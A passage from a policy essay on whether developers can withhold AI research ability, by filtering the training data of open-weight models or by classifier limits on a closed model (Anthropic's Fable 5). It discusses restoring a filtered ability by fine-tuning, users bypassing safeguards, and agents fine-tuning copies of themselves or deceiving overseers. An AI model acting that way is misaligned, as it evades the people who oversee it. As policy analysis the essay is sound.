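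O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models, because users can fine-tune them or supply the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while, but not as models become more capable. A robust safeguard would have to keep a model from learning the subject later and from reasoning about it when the material is in the prompt. Finding such a safeguard looks like a hard scientific problem, and O'Brien wants developers to invest heavily in it.

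Filtering might still limit an agent that has to find the papers itself. Human experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for answers in their field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

### How close the unfiltered rivals are

There is no reason to restore the withheld ability to a filtered model if an unfiltered one is just as good. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three months on average in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

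The lag depends on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Best open-weight model compared with closed models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Four months behind | May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, UK government institute | Four to seven months behind | August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | Six to seven months behind | October 2026 |
| Assembling furniture from photographs | About seven months behind | September 2026 |

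The UK figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A more detailed test by CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, illustrates such a lag. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, ahead of an earlier open-weight model's 24%. But in 41 attempts it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the most capable models did achieve.

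Open-weight models are closer to closed models in programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. On PostTrainBench, the nearest thing to a test of AI research, Kimi K3 came within two points of Claude Opus 4.8, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Someone who wants an open-weight model for this kind of research can therefore use Kimi K3 instead of restoring the withheld ability to a filtered model of the same strength.

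Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent example of this problem. In October 2026, the company reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did this by cutting hacking data. But K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more post-training, so removing data at that stage could not remove what K3 had learned in pretraining. Anyone could also use K3 itself, whose weights were already public. O'Brien thinks even Moonshot's own tests show a fairly weak reduction.

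### How much delay a filter could buy

Even a filter that people eventually undo could give developers and governments time to prepare. Suppose that $T_{\text{restore}}$ is the time until someone publishes a restored version of the filtered model, and $T_{\text{rival}}$ is the time until an equally good unfiltered open-weight model appears. The public then gets the ability after

$$T_{\text{delay}} = \min(T_{\text{restore}}, T_{\text{rival}})$$

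If the filtered model is no stronger than existing open-weight models, $T_{\text{rival}}$ is zero and the filter causes no delay. If it matches the best closed models, $T_{\text{rival}}$ is probably about four months, based on the average lag. The lag could be longer for research skill, but no one has measured it directly.

The computing to restore the ability would take much less than four months. With 100 chips, a start-up could record as many sessions as the RSI-Dojo team in about 29 hours, and a large cluster could train the model on the literature in less than a day. Building practice tasks, choosing data and testing the results would take longer, so the whole job might take a capable team weeks or a few months. A state or rival laboratory with a strong model of its own would face almost no delay.

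The value of such a delay depends on how people use it. In cybersecurity, defenders can use it to repair software before attackers get a better tool. In AI research, it helps only if developers and governments make enough progress on safety in the meantime, and a few months may be too short.

A rule requiring all developers to filter would increase $T_{\text{rival}}$, because no new unfiltered models would appear. Forethought's proposed international agreement, which would allow companies to sell AI that cannot do AI research, could be a starting point. But the rule would not remove the copies of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro that people already have. The rule would become more useful as those models fell behind newer ones, provided every country with a leading developer joined. People could also still restore the withheld ability to filtered models, so $T_{\text{restore}}$ would still limit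 the delay.

Without a common rule, every developer can defend a release by citing models that others have already released. OpenAI partly justified publishing gpt-oss by noting that, on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues warn that each new model may add only a little to what is already available, but a series of such releases can still lead to very dangerous models. They therefore recommend judging a model's total risk as well as how much it adds.

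### A model that is safer as published

A filter could also reduce risk among people who never retrain the model. Most users run an open-weight model with little or no change. If the model is bad at AI research, their copies are less able to start improving AI systems when nobody intended them to. The forum proposal to remove machine learning papers had a similar aim, since its author worried about models deceiving their overseers rather than about malicious customers.

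Being able to restore the ability easily does little to weaken this reply, since a person would still have to decide to undo the filter. Search tools pose a greater danger, because an agent could read the missing papers while working. It might even try to fine-tune a copy of itself, but a filtered model would probably be bad at this kind of work, which PostTrainBench measures, so it might need help from a person or an unfiltered agent. None of the filtering experiments described earlier tested this.

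The benefit of withholding would also shrink if a restored version became popular. People who only want a better programming assistant might choose that version because it scores higher. A developer could reduce this risk by making sure the filter does not weaken the model at ordinary programming.

The table shows how well each reply stands up for the three kinds of restorer.

| Reply to the argument | Hobbyist | Start-up or university group | Rival laboratory or state |
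|---|---|---|---|
| The price deters casual users | Holds until someone shares a restored model | Fails | Fails |
| Skill costs more than facts | Holds unless good recordings are public | Holds in part, since routine skill costs tens of thousands of dollars or less | Mostly fails |
| Delay has value | Holds if no equal unfiltered model exists | Holds for perhaps weeks or months | Fails if it has a strong model of its own |
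| A rule could remove unfiltered rivals | Holds for new models | Holds for new models | Holds only if its government joins and enforces the rule |
| The model is safer as published | Holds for users who do not retrain it or supply papers | Holds until the group retrains it | Barely matters, since it has other models |

None of the replies would stop a capable and determined group for long. The first and last still matter if the aim is to protect against many careless users, a more modest goal than keeping AI research ability from rivals.

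### Anthropic's limits on a closed model

A developer that keeps its weights private can restrict the use of an ability without removing it from the model. Anthropic chose this approach for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Its classifiers check users' requests for attempts to develop leading language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives as examples building pretraining pipelines, setting up training across many chips, and designing AI chips.

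According to the original version, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Claude less effective without telling the user, by altering prompts, changing the model's internal activity or using a small fine-tuned addition to its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Many researchers and developers objected to the policy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called it "appalling". Some objectors were not competing with Anthropic. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes training two small models for a travel app. If Claude gave bad advice on such a project, the developer could not tell whether it had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had secretly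 limited it.

Anthropic soon made the limits visible and apologised for making what it called the wrong tradeoff, according to Willison. A user called frb reposted the company's explanation in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so it would have needed more time to make them robust. It had thought that hidden safeguards could be narrower and produce fewer false alarms.

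Under the revised policy, Anthropic's apps send a flagged request to its latest Claude Opus model and tell the user. Developers who connect their own programs to Claude get a refusal with a reason by default, and can choose to have another model answer instead. Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model produces no text, to discourage coordinated attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger the limit. In September 2026, the rules still applied to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

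Anthropic's main reason for withholding is that Claude could help other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards, though the company admits that it is unsure how serious this risk is. It also argues that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and that classifiers enforce those terms against the people most willing to break them. it-daily's *AI safety controls become transparent* reports a further argument about national security, based on the US and allied lead in advanced chips and software.

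These limits have advantages over filtering. Anthropic changed them within days, and it can relax them for particular users or tighten them if someone finds a way around them. None of that is possible once the weights are public. The drawback is that the ability stays in the model, so anyone who stole the weights would have it.

When Anthropic introduced the visible version of the limits, it sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which scored about the same on PostTrainBench as the freely available Kimi K3. At least on that narrow test, Anthropic was withholding only Fable's advantage over models that people could already use.

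Classifiers have difficulty separating dangerous research from ordinary work, as a filter would. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between developing leading language models and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry. O'Brien has encountered this problem while researching the safety of pretraining. Fable could still organise and monitor training runs, but the classifiers flagged work on making them faster, especially analysis of how efficiently the chips were running.

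### Who gains from withholding

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objects that Anthropic's limits concentrate power. In a thread that Willison quotes, he proposes the opposite rule, under which the laboratory with the best model would not use it for research on leading AI systems, while everyone else could. He argues that the best models would then stop advancing and no single company would gain too large a lead. Howard does not want to slow AI research and would rather open it up to more people, but he thinks a company that does want to slow it should start with itself.

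Howard's rule might not stop progress, because other laboratories could use the best model to build a better one, and the cycle could repeat if the restriction then passed to the new leader. But the point about power is stronger, because Anthropic uses its best models for the kind of work it restricts. In November 2026, co-founder Tom Brown told investors that Claude Mythos had got Anthropic's models running on a new family of chips in three days. Similar work had previously taken dozens of engineers several months.

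A filtered open-weight model could create the same imbalance if its developer trained an unfiltered version for its own researchers and published only the filtered one. States and rival laboratories could manage without the published model, so the filter would mostly affect small companies, universities and individuals, the groups that defenders of open weights most want to help. Casper and colleagues, who want better safeguards, also recognise that open weights spread power more widely and allow independent research. They cite the release of DeepSeek R1, which let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the best available.

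Not everyone who opposes Anthropic's limits supports open weights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the hidden limits "shockingly hostile" in June. In July, as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, he warned of "full AI communism" if open weights came to dominate, according to Scientific American.

The objection that filtering concentrates power also conflicts with the argument that filtering is pointless. If people can restore the missing ability cheaply and share the result, a filter cannot keep it from small companies and universities for long, so it cannot concentrate much power. If restoration is expensive enough to preserve the developer's advantage, the filter does withhold something.
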